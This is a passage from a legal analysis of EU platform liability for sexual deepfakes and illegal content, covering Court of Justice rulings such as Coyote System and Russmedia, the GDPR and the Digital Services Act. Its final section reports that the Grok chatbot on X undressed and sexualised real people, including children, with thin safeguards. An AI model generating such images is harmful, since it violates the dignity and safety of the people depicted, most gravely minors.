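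The court held Meta liable. Nicolas (2026), in *Meta haftet für Fake-Werbung auf Facebook und Instagram*, reported that the court found violations of the company's and the founder's personality rights and that the judgment was not yet final on 23 September. ZDFheute's *Meta haftet für Fake-Werbung auf Instagram und Facebook* added that Meta was considering legal steps. The case closely resembles the deepfake problem because both involve a real person's face in material he never approved and copies that return faster than he can report them.

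Penfrat (2026), a digital rights advocate, noted that the Frankfurt judges named the social networks Mastodon and Bluesky as examples of better-protected services because their feeds are chronological. But Bluesky also offers algorithmic feeds, some of them written by outside developers. When a user subscribes to an outside developer's feed, it is unclear whether Bluesky, the developer or the user determines the order of posts. In *The Algorithm, Singular*, Hof (2026) sees a problem in applying the ruling to open social networks, because they have no single algorithm to examine.

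### Knowledge through a partnership contract

A month after *Coyote System*, the Court narrowed the exemption in a different way. *AGCOM v Google Ireland* (16 July 2026) arose after the Italian communications regulator fined Google €750,000 and ordered it to remove YouTube videos that promoted online gambling, in breach of Italian law. The creator belonged to YouTube's partner programme, under which Google and creators share advertising revenue. The CJEU's *Google may be held liable for the YouTube videos* (2026) reports that Google had checked the channel's theme, its most viewed or newest videos and the accompanying metadata before signing the contract.

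The Court held that a company carrying out such a review acquires specific knowledge of the essential content of a set of videos and can no longer claim to be an intermediary for them. The Italian court must still verify whether Google could reasonably have been unaware that the channel was mainly about gambling. A footnote in the press release repeats the *Coyote System* rule on algorithmic control, although the Court based its decision on knowledge.

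The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights organisation, objects that the Court treated an eligibility check as knowledge of illegal content. The objection is fair in general, because a reviewer who knows what a channel is about does not know whether each video is lawful. It is weaker on these facts because Italy prohibits nearly all gambling advertising, so anyone who saw that the channel promoted gambling had seen most of what made it illegal. The ruling would fit a partner channel devoted to undressing celebrities with AI, but it would be much harder to apply to a channel of harmless face-swap comedy that posts one sexual deepfake after the review. The ruling does not help the accountant, because the classmate who posted her picture had no contract with the forum.

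### The argument over the new test

The critics' main complaint is that the Court has confused organising content with controlling it. EFF argues that every host has some power over what it stores, so the exemption would mean little if that power were enough to lose it. It would instead ask who controls the information itself, which is roughly Saugmandsgaard Øe's test of 2020. It expects the ruling to push platforms towards monitoring what people say and deleting lawful posts to be safe. The critics have a further argument in *Google France* that deserves more attention than it has received. In that case the Court knew that Google set the order of the advertisements and still did not regard this as decisive.

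FitzGerald is as troubled by the manner of the ruling as by its result. The Court publishes no dissents and, in his view, did not convincingly explain so large a change. He fears that judges may have overturned a legislative choice without foreseeing the effects, most of which would fall on American and Chinese companies, because foreign firms supply more than 80 per cent of Europe's digital products and services. Writing for a Washington technology think tank, Johnson (2026) drew a similar lesson from Frankfurt in *European Courts Set a Dangerous Precedent for Platform Liability*, urging governments to pursue the fraudsters and keep liability tied to knowledge.

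Dreyfus' *Online platform liability and algorithms* (2026) presents the judgment as strengthening trade mark owners' position against platforms that decide which content to publish, promote or demote. The case for the Court's approach is stronger than the critics allow. The legislature created the exemption for companies that stored other people's files and had no practical way of knowing what they contained. A company that selects one picture from millions and shows it to strangers has done more than store it, even if no employee ever looked at it. That selection caused most of the harm to the accountant.

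The Court's remedy remains weak. A platform that loses the exemption because of its ranking system can face claims over everything the system shows, including items nobody could have recognised as illegal. National law partly softens this, since many claims for damages require fault. The accountant would still have to show that the forum breached a duty by recommending her picture before she reported it.

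Member States would also be limited in what they could require. In the half of the judgment about pornographic websites, the Court held that a Member State may not apply general and abstract obligations to services established in another Member State. It may only take individual, proportionate measures against a given service. Except in urgent cases, it must first ask the home state to act and notify both that state and the Commission. Most of the large American platforms have their EU base in Ireland, so France could not pass a law making all of them scan uploads. The Charter would still rule out filters that cannot adequately distinguish lawful from unlawful content.

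### Does the ruling carry over to the DSA?

The Court interpreted the e-Commerce Directive, but the DSA has since replaced that directive's articles on hosting and monitoring. A platform that faces a claim today will argue that the DSA has made the ruling redundant, as the Irish Examiner's *EU Court of Justice ruling may have just radically changed social media* anticipated. *Grand Chamber clarifies age verification obligations, the country-of-origin principle and intermediary liability* (Sousa, 2026) says only that the ruling may influence how the two laws develop together.

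The three recent rulings on the hosting exemption seem likely to carry over to the DSA. Article 6 DSA repeats the old provision almost word for word, and recital 18 denies the exemptions to a provider whose active role gives it knowledge of, "or control over", the information. Baneke and colleagues therefore consider the rulings relevant under the DSA. The Frankfurt court has already refused Meta the exemption under Article 6, and even EFF doubts that the Court would have decided differently under the DSA.

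The history and structure of the DSA count against the new test. According to EFF, legislators rejected proposals during the negotiations to deny the exemption to platforms that optimise, classify, organise or promote content. They wrote the *YouTube and Cyando* ruling into recital 22, under which recommendations based on users' profiles do not prove specific knowledge. They also regulated recommender systems in detail, treating them as a normal part of an online platform. Defenders of the new test can answer that recital 22 concerns only knowledge, and that *Coyote System* made control a separate ground for losing the exemption.

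A literal transfer would also have an absurd result. The DSA defines an online platform as a type of hosting service, and it defines hosting in nearly the same words that the Court found inapplicable to a service with algorithmic control. If a ranked feed were not hosting, the largest social networks would escape the notice-and-action duty and all the other duties that the DSA places on hosts and platforms.

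One solution is to treat neutrality as a condition of the exemption but not of being a host. A social network with a ranked feed would then remain subject to the DSA's duties but lose the Article 6 exemption. The ban on general monitoring might still protect it, because Article 8 DSA covers "providers of intermediary services" and no longer contains the phrase that tied the old ban to the services covered by the exemptions. Under that reading, D Young & Co's conclusion about monitoring duties would hold for the directive but not for the DSA. The Court has not ruled on this, and the drafters may have dropped the phrase only to shorten the text. This is the most important open question about who can still rely on the ban.

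### Voluntary scanning and the puzzle of control

Platforms worried even before 2026 that looking for illegal content might make them too active to be neutral. Under Article 7 DSA, a provider does not become ineligible for the liability exemptions "solely because" it investigates on its own initiative or takes other measures to detect and remove illegal content, provided that it acts diligently and in good faith. The same protection covers measures needed to comply with EU law, or with national law that respects EU law. Under Recital 26, courts should disregard such measures when they assess neutrality. The recital also links diligence to using tools reliable enough to keep errors to a minimum.

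Article 7 protects a provider's search but not its response to what it finds. Suppose the forum voluntarily runs a nudity detector that flags the accountant's picture, and a moderator opens it. If the moderator recognises the accountant and knows that she never posed for it, the forum has actual knowledge and must act quickly. If the moderator sees only a nude adult, the forum probably lacks actual knowledge. It is less clear whether a machine's score can count as knowledge when no human has reviewed it. This matters to companies that leave up material their own systems have flagged, as Baneke and colleagues report Meta did with scam adverts.

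The word "solely" sets the other limit. A platform that is neutral apart from its scanning stays neutral. But a platform that already controls content through its feed loses the exemption because of the feed, whether or not it scans.

The DSA obliges the very largest platforms to reduce the risks their services create, which can mean changing a recommender system so that sexual deepfakes spread less. But a platform that demotes suspected deepfakes uses an algorithm to set the order of priority in which information appears, and under *Coyote System* that is evidence of control. *When Hosting Becomes Doing* (Baneke, Wolters and Ciusca, 2026) describes an inherent tension between these duties and neutrality.

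A platform that demotes deepfakes because the DSA requires it is taking a measure to comply with EU law, so under Article 7 a court should ignore the demotion. Arguably, the platform is not acting in its own interest either. But Article 7 cannot excuse the ranking that existed before the demotion, because no provision of the DSA obliges a platform to rank posts by how long they hold attention.

A platform that has lost the exemption may be liable for illegal pictures it has never seen. This gives it a strong reason to scan every upload, even though Article 8 forbids the authorities to order it to do so. Recital 30, which warns against monitoring duties that arise "de facto", was meant to prevent something like this, but it gives a platform no defence when a private claimant sues for damages.

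Showing uploads in order of posting would cost a smaller service much less than it would cost the largest platforms. If the image forum did this, it would probably keep both protections, and fewer strangers would see the accountant's picture. But the forum would have no legal reason to look for the picture, and she would still have to find it herself.

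## Data protection law as a route to screening before publication

Even if the forum showed its pictures in order of posting, data protection law might oblige it to look for the accountant's. On 2 December 2025, half a year before *Coyote System*, the Court of Justice ruled that an online marketplace must screen some adverts before it publishes them. The marketplace could not rely on the hosting exemption or the ban on general monitoring.

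The ruling interprets the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has governed the use of personal data in the EU since May 2018. Personal data are any information about an identifiable person, such as a name, a phone number or a recognisable photograph. "Processing" covers nearly anything one can do with such data, including publishing them. Whoever decides why and how to process them is the "controller" and must be able to prove that the processing is lawful. Parties who decide this together are joint controllers.

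Article 9 GDPR sets stricter rules for sensitive data, prohibiting its processing unless an exception applies, such as the explicit consent of the person concerned. Sensitive data covers information on ethnic origin, political opinions, religion, trade union membership, health, sex life or sexual orientation, as well as genetic data and biometric data used to identify someone.

### The advert and the Romanian courts

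The CJEU's judgment in *X v Russmedia Digital SRL, Inform Media Press SRL* (2025) concerned a Romanian site for classified adverts. On 1 August 2018 an unidentified person posted an advert there that falsely presented a woman as offering sexual services. It included her phone number and photographs of her, used without her consent. She contacted the operator, Russmedia Digital, which removed the advert in less than an hour. By then, other websites had copied it and named the original source, as Greenberg Traurig's *CJEU's Russmedia Decision Expands Platform Controller Duties Under GDPR* recounts. Those copies stayed online.

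Russmedia had quickly done what notice and action requires of a host, but the woman still sued. A court in Cluj-Napoca awarded her €7,000 for the harm to her image, honour, reputation and private life and for the unlawful processing of her data. A second court reversed the award because Russmedia had only hosted the advert, had no duty to check what it stored and had removed the advert quickly.

She then went to the Cluj Court of Appeal, arguing that the exemption did not cover liability under the GDPR. The judges noted that existing case law dealt with illegality reported after publication. They doubted whether a platform should need a notice when an advert is manifestly unlawful and deeply harmful, and in June 2023 they referred the case to the Court of Justice.

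### How the marketplace became a controller

Russmedia had not written the advert and did not know that it was false. Under the Court's earlier case law, a company is a controller only if it influences the processing for its own purposes (paragraph 58). The Court found such a purpose in Russmedia's terms of use (paragraph 67). The company claimed no ownership of the adverts but reserved the right to copy, distribute, modify and translate them, pass them to partners and delete them without a valid reason. It therefore published the data at least partly for its own commercial and advertising purposes.

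Russmedia and the advertiser were joint controllers, even though Russmedia did not share the advertiser's wish to harm the woman. Russmedia's own purpose was to make adverts accessible to the public, and by accepting anonymous ones it had made it easier to publish people's data without their consent (paragraph 69). An operator also helps to determine the means of processing when it decides how adverts appear, how long they stay up, under which headings and in what classification (paragraph 72). Joint controllers are not necessarily equally responsible, since each one's share depends on the circumstances (paragraph 63).

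A company can become a controller more easily than it can lose the hosting exemption. In *Coyote System*, the Court said that categorising and indexing information did not amount to control over it, but in *Russmedia*, headings and classification helped make the operator a controller. A site that lists uploads by date under fixed headings may be a neutral host under the hosting exemption and also a controller under data protection law. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) adds that a platform can be a controller for any personal data in its users' posts, sensitive or not.

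### The duties

The GDPR requires controllers to take "appropriate technical and organisational measures" and to be able to prove that they comply. From these broad provisions the CJEU derived much more precise duties. They apply to a marketplace operator who knows or ought to know that advertisers are generally liable to post sensitive data on the site, and they begin when the operator designs the service (paragraph 97). The operator must:

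- identify adverts that contain sensitive data before publishing them (paragraph 97);
- collect and verify the advertiser's identity, and check whether the advertiser is the person whose data appear (paragraphs 102 to 104);
- if not, refuse the advert, unless the advertiser can show that this person gave explicit consent or that another Article 9 exception applies (paragraph 105);
- take security measures to stop others from copying published adverts with sensitive data to other websites (paragraphs 121 to 126).

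The duty against copying is the least demanding in practice. An operator must consider every available technique for blocking copies, but the copying of an advert does not prove that its measures were inadequate (paragraph 123). No website can stop a visitor from photographing the screen. The Court traced the woman's loss of control over her data to the unlawful first publication (paragraph 125), which the other three duties are meant to prevent. It left the Romanian judges to decide whether Russmedia had done enough to block copies.

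### Why neither protection helped

Article 1(5)(b) of the e-Commerce Directive excludes questions covered by data protection law from the directive. The Court had already held in *La Quadrature du Net* (2020) that the directive cannot undermine the GDPR (paragraph 130). An operator therefore cannot use the hosting exemption to avoid liability for breaching the GDPR (paragraph 131). Article 2(4) GDPR seems to contradict this, because it leaves the directive's liability rules intact. The Court took it to mean that a company with GDPR duties may still use the exemption in other matters (paragraph 134), presumably including an ordinary defamation claim.

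The Court addressed the ban on general monitoring only in paragraph 132. It held that the ban, like the exemption, cannot interfere with the GDPR. It added, without giving a reason or citing a judgment, that the duty to comply with the GDPR "cannot, in any event, be classified as such a general monitoring obligation".

The argument from the directive's scope may be harder to make under the DSA, because the directive does not apply to data protection questions at all, whereas the DSA applies "without prejudice" to the GDPR. Linklaters, in *Does Russmedia mean indeterminate liability for online platforms?*, notes the difference but expects the same result. Wünschelbaum, in *Without Prejudice to What?*, finds that such clauses keep a later law from displacing the GDPR but leave open how both can govern the same processing. In Wünschelbaum's account, courts must balance the competing interests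 within the GDPR, whose open terms leave room for the requirements of other laws.

A platform could accept that the GDPR applies but argue that a measure requiring it to examine everybody's posts is not "appropriate", because Article 8 DSA prohibits general monitoring obligations. The Court has not considered this argument.

### What makes the duty specific?

Suppose a marketplace receives 20,000 adverts a day and 200 of them contain sensitive data. Only 200 advertisers need an identity check, but the operator cannot know which ones until its staff or software have looked at all 20,000.

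By the standards of the earlier cases, the duty to screen adverts before publication looks like general monitoring. No court has examined the adverts, and nobody has supplied a file to compare them with. The category of sensitive data ranges from illness to trade union membership, and the duty has no end date. Senftleben and Angelopoulos would call it general, and a duty with so vague a target would hardly pass even Saugmandsgaard Øe's more lenient test.

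The best defence of the screening duty is that it makes the operator check its own conduct. On the Court's reasoning, Russmedia was publishing the woman's data for its own ends, much as a newspaper prints classified adverts, and a newspaper that checks its adverts is not monitoring other people. But if being a controller is enough to take screening outside the ban, the ban protects a platform only when its users' posts contain no personal data, and most posts on a social network contain some.

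The duty also requires little of the legal assessment that the Court refused to impose in *Glawischnig-Piesczek*. Russmedia would have had to ask who was placing the advert, but not to find out whether the woman really offered sexual services. Still, an operator must use judgement to decide what counts as sensitive and whether the evidence of consent is good enough.

A marketplace could reduce scanning by requiring every advertiser in certain sections, such as adult services, to verify their identity, because it would not need to search those sections for sensitive adverts. A malicious advertiser could still file the same advert under furniture, so the rest of the site would need some kind of filter. Under Article 25 GDPR, how thorough that filter must be depends on the risk, the cost and the state of the technology. These factors limit the duty to screen more effectively than the argument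 that the duty is specific rather than general.

### The critics and the reply

*CJEU's Russmedia decision*, by the law firm Bird & Bird, questions whether the duties are proportionate and workable for small companies and for sites with many adverts. A large marketplace can buy identity checks from a supplier, but a local one that publishes free adverts may find it cheaper to refuse anything that mentions a person's health or private life.

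The ruling also reverses the default that the Court set in *Poland v Parliament and Council*, which required lawful uploads to get through from the start. Here an advert containing someone else's sensitive data stays offline until the advertiser proves that person's consent. The Court weighed the rights to private life and data protection at length but did not weigh the advertisers' freedom of expression.

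Its definition of sensitive data makes this worse, because it includes sensitive information that a reader can deduce (paragraph 52). If one partner in a gay couple advertises for a flatmate, the advert reveals the other partner's sexual orientation, and on a strict reading the other partner must explicitly consent. Linklaters raises the same problem for social networks, asking whether a platform would have to check with both people in a celebratory post.

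Defenders can reply that the Court ruled on narrow facts, which involved sensitive data, anonymous adverts, and terms of use that let the operator exploit what others posted. The German law firm Heuking (2026) reads the judgment as an exception to notice and takedown "at least" for marketplaces, and only under certain circumstances. Korpisaari (2026), in *The CJEU's Russmedia Judgment*, writes only that an operator "may qualify" as a joint controller.

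This reply is convincing on the screening duties, which the Court stated only for sensitive data and only for operators with reason to expect such data. It is less convincing on who counts as a controller, because broad licences over users' content are common and paragraph 72 describes what almost any organised website does. It is also unclear whether the duties are limited to sites that allow anonymous posting. The Court relied on anonymity in finding that Russmedia had made the unlawful publication easier, but did not say that a site with registered users would escape the duties.

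### A sexual deepfake under *Russmedia*

Victims of deepfakes benefit most from paragraph 53, where the CJEU held that data about a person's sex life remain sensitive even if they are untrue and harmful. Without that holding, the poster of a fake could argue that an invented sexual act reveals nothing about anyone. The accountant's picture carries her name and face, so it relates to an identifiable person however the body was made. A simple nude is slightly less certain to count as sensitive data than a sexual act, since nakedness alone does not describe a sex life. Given the Court's broad definition, a judge would probably treat both as sensitive.

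The forum would ask whether the uploader is the woman shown and, if not, demand proof that she consented. The classmate could not meet either condition. The forum would not have to guess whether she agreed, because data protection law puts the burden of proving consent on the uploader. It also would not have to determine whether AI made the picture, because the rule is the same for real and fake nudes.

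Two conditions remain. The forum must be a controller, which is likely because it recommends pictures to other users, and even more likely if its terms let it reuse them. It must also have reason to expect sensitive data. A forum with a section for nudes could hardly deny this, but one that bans nudity could deny it until complaints showed that users were ignoring the ban.

The identity check creates its own privacy risks. To check whether the uploader is the woman in the picture, the forum would probably have to compare the uploader's face with an identity document or a live photograph, and biometric data used in this way are also sensitive. The forum would build up identity records of people who post intimate pictures of themselves. If those records leaked, the harm could be as serious as that caused by many deepfakes.

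If the forum had these duties and neglected them, the accountant could claim compensation under Article 82 GDPR for the damage this caused, and the forum would avoid liability only by proving that it was not in any way responsible. She could claim even if no one had reported the picture. Under the DSA, by contrast, the forum was not liable for the four days before her report as long as it remained a neutral host.

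### The Board's guidelines

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, has issued *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR*. The draft, from September 2025, predates *Russmedia* and has no section on marketplaces. The final version, adopted on 17 September 2026, adds a section on the specific obligations of online marketplaces for adverts containing personal data.

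The Board put this section in the chapter on advertising, apart from the one on voluntary scanning. The heading mentions marketplaces and no other hosts, which suggests that the Board sees *Russmedia* mainly as a rule for marketplaces. But it refers to personal data in general, so the section may reach beyond sensitive data.

A platform that scans voluntarily, as Article 7 DSA permits, also processes personal data and needs a legal basis for doing so. In the draft, the EDPB considered "legitimate interests" the most suitable one. The platform must pursue a legitimate aim, process only the data needed for it, and show that its users' interests do not outweigh it. Detecting illegal content counts as a legitimate aim. The balance depends partly on whether users would reasonably expect the scanning and whether it affects children. The platform must also tell users what it does. The Board warned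 that even a low error rate produces many mistakes on a very large service.

The draft urged platforms to avoid processing personal data in this work as far as possible. Thirty-three organisations and individuals commented, more than half of them companies or business associations. According to the EDPB's report on the consultation (2026), the final text acknowledges that detecting illegal content often requires personal data, and a new paragraph clarifies the legal basis for voluntary investigations.

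Screening under *Russmedia* is compulsory, so its natural legal basis is compliance with a legal obligation. In the draft, the Board insisted that such an obligation be clear, precise and foreseeable, and the phrase "appropriate measures" is hardly precise. But Wünschelbaum notes that the Court has accepted case law as part of a legal basis, so the judgment itself may make the obligation precise enough for marketplaces. A social network that scanned every post because of *Russmedia* would have a weaker claim to this legal basis.

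Article 9 of the GDPR creates a further problem because a filter that searches for sexual images itself handles sensitive data. One participant in the consultation objected that applying the article to incidental processing could obstruct the removal of illegal content. The EDPB now recognises content moderation as a matter of substantial public interest, but it did so when discussing the GDPR's limits on fully automated decisions. Article 9 also has an exception for substantial public interest, and platforms will probably argue that it covers their filters.

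The EDPB also wrote in the draft that Article 8 DSA prevents both EU and national law from imposing general monitoring. This is difficult to reconcile with *Russmedia*. Less than three months after the draft, the Court derived a screening duty from the GDPR, which is EU law. Both can be right only if that duty is specific rather than general, or if Article 8 does not apply to the GDPR.

### From marketplaces to social networks

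Hamburg's data protection authority applied the ruling to hosts in general from the start. The Hamburg DPA's *EuGH Urteil in der Rechtssache Russmedia* (2025), a press release, states that a host is responsible as a controller even if it does not know of illegal content, and that this responsibility begins before publication. In May 2026 the authority published a paper on how far the ruling's principles apply to social media (Hamburg DPA, 2026). Captain Compliance's *The EU's Top Court Just Redrew the Lines*, a software vendor's summary, reports that the authority regards the duties on social media as proportionate to the risk, so that they vary with the type of account, the content, the fundamental rights at stake and the severity of the possible harm. An anonymous account that posts nudes would presumably need closer checks than a newspaper's page.

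The authority's view does not bind the courts. In September 2026, *Does social media's liability shield still hold after recent EU court rulings?* (Brandstätter, 2026) still treated the position of social networks after *Russmedia*, *Coyote System* and the YouTube ruling as an open question.

German courts can help victims without requiring screening before publication. Seven weeks after *Russmedia*, the higher regional court in Munich ruled on a case about fake accounts on a social network (OLG München, 2026). It held that Article 6(4) DSA allows a court to order the network to block future fake accounts that are identical to the reported ones or essentially the same, even if the victim does not complain again. Such an order follows *Glawischnig-Piesczek* because a judge has first examined a particular fake.

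The Munich approach would protect the accountant when somebody uploads her picture a second time. She could stop the first upload only by relying on *Russmedia*, and only if a court treated an image forum like a marketplace.

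## What the Digital Services Act makes platforms do about deepfakes

The Digital Services Act does not require the image forum to check a picture before publishing it. The Act relies mainly on reports from victims and others, and it places more duties on larger services. Only the very largest must go beyond handling individual reports and reduce the risks their own design creates. These risk duties come closest to a duty to search for deepfakes, although no article mentions searching.

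### Notices, trusted flaggers and persistent offenders

Article 16 requires every host to decide on the notices it receives, and this remains the forum's central duty. People who report the sexual abuse of a child may stay anonymous. A host that uses software to decide on a notice must tell the person who sent it. Under Article 18, a host that learns of a suspected crime threatening someone's life or safety must also inform the police or a judicial authority. Child abuse would presumably qualify, but a nude deepfake of an adult usually would not, so the forum could delete the accountant's picture without reporting the classmate.

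Online platforms have further duties unless they are micro or small enterprises. EU rules define a small enterprise as one with fewer than 50 staff and at most €10 million in turnover or assets, regardless of its audience. A forum with eight million users, 30 employees and little revenue would therefore be exempt.

A larger forum would have to give priority to notices from trusted flaggers. These are organisations, such as a helpline for victims of image abuse, that a national regulator has recognised for their expertise, accuracy and independence from platforms. The platform must decide on their notices without undue delay, but it need not agree with them. A flagger that sends many inaccurate notices can lose its status. Article 8 does not prevent flaggers from searching a site on their own initiative, so they can take over some of the searching from victims, though the DSA doesn't oblige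 them to.

Platforms above the size limit must also suspend users who frequently post manifestly illegal content, after a warning. The classmate posted one picture, so this rule would not apply to him. He and the accountant could contest the forum's decision for at least six months, and the forum could not use software alone to decide their complaints.

### Risk duties of the largest services

Article 34 requires very large platforms and search engines to assess the systemic risks of their services every year, and before they introduce any function likely to have a critical impact on those risks. Sexual deepfakes fall under at least three of the listed risks, namely the spread of illegal content, harm to fundamental rights such as dignity and private life, and gender-based violence. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining systemic risk*, argues that the duty concerns how a service works rather than individual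 posts. The assessment must cover recommender systems, moderation, advertising and the use of data.

Article 35 requires "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks the platform has identified. It lists eleven examples, from redesigning the interface to cooperating with trusted flaggers. Recital 87 adds that very large pornographic platforms should quickly remove intimate or manipulated material that victims report.

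The European Board for Digital Services (2026), which is made up of the national regulators and chaired by the Commission, reviewed a year of risk reports and other evidence up to February 2026. It found that sexual deepfakes, mostly of women and minors, had spread widely on some of the largest services.

### Marking deepfakes

Article 35(1)(k) covers deepfakes without using the word. It describes a generated or manipulated image, audio recording or video that "appreciably resembles" existing persons, objects, places or events and falsely appears authentic. A platform adopting this measure marks such items prominently so that users can recognise them, and gives users an easy way to indicate them.

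Taylor Wessing points out that the article can cover a photograph altered by hand, because it does not require the use of AI. But the article covers much less than all synthetic content, since it excludes AI-written text and cartoons that nobody would take for real scenes.

Under Article 35, the largest platforms' measures against serious risks "may include, where applicable" eleven examples, one of which is marking deepfakes, according to the text published by the Council of the European Union. A platform may choose other measures if they work, so Taylor Wessing also overstates the duty when it describes Article 35 as requiring these platforms to mark deepfakes proactively. Still, a platform that has recorded deceptive deepfakes as a serious risk would find it hard to explain why it ignored the one measure written for them.

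Marking leaves the item online. For a deceptive but lawful deepfake, such as an invented video of a minister praising a rival party, Taylor Wessing sees this as a deliberate choice of transparency over deletion. Marking does little for the accountant, because the picture humiliates her even if viewers know it is fake. A labelled picture would still be illegal, and the forum would still have to remove it. A sexual deepfake that its creator openly labels as fake may even fall outside point (k), since it no longer appears authentic, but it is just as illegal.

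The rights to a statement of reasons and to an internal complaint cover removal, demotion and other restrictions on visibility, as well as suspensions and lost payments. A label alone does none of these things, so a photographer whose genuine picture is wrongly labelled as fake may be unable to use these rights to contest the label. The rights would probably apply if the label also reduced the picture's reach.

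The labelling tool requires no scanning, since the platform only has to give users a button. But people like the classmate won't press it. Taylor Wessing concludes that "effective" measures require platforms to develop their own systems for detecting unlabelled deepfakes, and it expects a costly arms race between those systems and the generators. On that reading, platforms must examine users' uploads to comply with the labelling measure.

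### How a risk duty can lead to scanning

A platform can end up scanning everything even if no authority orders it to. For example, if a video platform with 60 million monthly users in the EU lists sexual deepfakes among its risks, it must adopt effective measures against them and show that they work.

At least once a year, the platform must pay an independent auditor to check its compliance. It must publish the audit report and explain how it has dealt with the auditor's recommendations. Auditors will probably find it easier to assess a filter, which produces a count of blocked files, than a redesigned feed, whose effect on deepfakes is hard to isolate. This may give platforms an incentive to choose filters, though the DSA does not prefer either measure.

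If the Commission suspects a breach, it can open proceedings and issue preliminary findings, in which it must explain what it thinks the platform should do. The platform may then offer commitments, and the Commission can make them binding and close the case. If the Commission makes an offer to scan every upload binding, the platform must do the scanning, and breaking that commitment can lead to as large a fine as breaking the law.

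Without commitments, the case may end in a non-compliance decision. The platform must then submit an action plan, and the Commission decides whether it is good enough. The Commission can also fine the platform up to 6 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, here €600 million, and impose daily penalties of up to 5 per cent of average daily turnover, about €1.4 million, until it complies. A filter is cheap compared with these sums, and its mistakes mostly harm users.

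On 3 December 2026, the European Commission took the preliminary view that Meta had neither properly assessed the risk of scam adverts on Facebook and Instagram nor taken adequate measures against it, although the risk had remained largely unchanged over four annual reports. According to the Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), millions of these adverts had generated billions of impressions in the EU. Some used AI-generated or manipulated material to impersonate public figures who had supposedly profited from an investment.

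The Commission's suggestions to Meta included verifying advertisers, exchanging warnings with banks, and "proactive and reactive measures to detect and act on scam ads". Proactive measures must involve examining adverts that nobody has reported. The findings are provisional, Meta can still reply, and the Commission presented its suggestions as examples. The suggestions also concern adverts, which are far fewer than users' posts and which Meta is paid to show. A similar suggestion about every photograph on Instagram would be much harder to reconcile with Article 8.

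### Is this general monitoring under another name?

Whether the risk duties breach Article 8 depends on how much choice a platform really has. The text of the DSA offers good support for the view that there is no breach. Article 35 requires platforms to reduce a risk but lets them choose how. None of its eleven examples is an upload filter, and the one that mentions removing content refers to reported content. Under recital 86, measures should take account of the company's economic capacity and the harm they might do to free expression. Under recital 30, the DSA imposes no general proactive duty.

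A platform worried about deepfakes could stop recommending posts from new accounts, slow down resharing, respond to victims within hours or withdraw a tool that produces fakes. None of these measures requires it to inspect every picture, so a platform that uses a filter instead does so by choice.

Those who see a filtering mandate can cite the words "de facto" in the same recital. If the Commission judges measures by their results and only a filter can achieve the required result, platforms have little real choice of measures. The Court of Justice reasoned this way about copyright filters in *Poland v Parliament and Council*.

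The duty is vague, which adds to the pressure, and the European Board for Digital Services has given platforms little help. The DSA expects the Board's annual reports to set out best practices, but both reports so far only describe what platforms do, and the Board warns that the second is not guidance on compliance.

Article 36 expressly leaves the choice of specific measures to the provider when the Commission uses its crisis powers. Article 35, which covers ordinary risks, contains no such sentence. The Commission could argue that it may therefore be more prescriptive about those risks, but it would be odd for platforms to have less freedom in normal times than in a crisis.

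As written, Article 35 probably respects the ban, because it requires platforms to reduce risks, not eliminate them, and they can often do so without scanning. A decision under it might still breach the ban. If the Commission rejected every action plan until a platform agreed to scan all uploads for sexual deepfakes, the platform would in effect have a general monitoring duty, much like the one in *Netlog*. The Commission would have a stronger legal position if it asked the platform to block copies of pictures that victims had already reported.

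Commitments are harder to classify because the platform formally volunteers them, but does so to end a case that could cost it 6 per cent of its turnover. A court that applied the ban to de facto obligations would ask whether the Commission had made clear that it would accept nothing less than scanning. The platform would be unlikely to sue, having agreed to the terms, and its users might struggle to bring a challenge.

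### Grok on X

A platform has much more choice when its own tool makes the deepfakes. Grok is an AI chatbot from the company that provides X, formerly Twitter. X has deployed it on the social network since 2024, partly to let users generate text and images, according to SCL's *European Commission investigates Grok and X recommender systems* (2026).

In late 2025 and early 2026, X users could give Grok a photograph of a real person and a short instruction for changing it. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, describes pictures of children whom Grok had undressed, placed in sexualised positions or shown suffering physical harm. Privacy International's *Collateral Damage* (2026) lists women, celebrities and politicians among the other targets, and notes that ordinary photographs posted online were enough. X supplied both the generator and the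 audience, whereas the accountant's classmate needed a separate app and a forum. Jaruszewski (2026), in *Musks Chatbot Grok verbreitet weiter sexualisierte Deepfakes*, reported that Grok was still producing sexualised images of well-known women and of minors on 7 January 2026, when Elon Musk already faced possible legal consequences.

Vergnolle reports that Grok generated and X spread at least 23,000 child sexual abuse images. The figure, which excludes images of adults, comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, and Vergnolle does not explain how the group arrived at it. Any such count depends on which images the counters sampled and how they judged people's ages, so the figure is better read as a rough indication of scale.

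Weak safeguards seem to have contributed. Vergnolle cites a press report, based on internal documents, that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. The chatbot had 83.5 million monthly users at the end of that year, according to an outside estimate. Claimants in lawsuits also allege that the company trained Grok on abuse images and omitted standard industry safeguards.

Vergnolle examined three annual risk reports from X and found that none mentioned Grok as a possible risk. The earliest probably predates Grok's arrival on the platform, but that does not excuse the later ones. Although X might argue that Grok is a separate product, Vergnolle studied how the companies and their technology fit together, found that Grok exists in three variants, and concluded that it is either part of X's service or a related system. Article 34 covers both, because it extends to a service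 "and its related systems". If platforms could leave an integrated chatbot out of the assessment, they could also leave out their riskiest features by placing them in another company.

The reports also treated child protection mainly as checking users' ages and limiting minors' access. One called child abuse material a "highly adversarial area" but rated its spread a "low risk item". Since the DSA ties countermeasures to the risks a platform has identified, a low rating like this reduces what the platform expects of itself.

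On 26 January 2026, the European Commission opened an investigation into whether X assessed and reduced the risks of putting Grok on its platform. The Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) lists manipulated sexual images, including possible child abuse material, as a risk that seems to have become reality. The Commission is also checking whether X produced a special risk assessment and sent it to the Commission before introducing functions with a critical impact on its risk profile. At the same time, it extended a case from December 2023 to cover X's switch to a recommender system based on Grok, as PPC Land's *Europe confronts X over Grok risks* reports.

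X's failure to assess the risks may be the easiest breach to prove. The Commission would have to show that Grok's image functions were likely to have a critical impact and that X did not assess them beforehand, but it would not have to establish how many deepfakes were acceptable or how well a filter should work. The remedy need not conflict with Article 8. X could make Grok refuse to undress people in photographs, which would mean checking requests to its own tool rather than searching users' posts. The problem of scanning arises only for deepfakes already in circulation and those that users bring from elsewhere.

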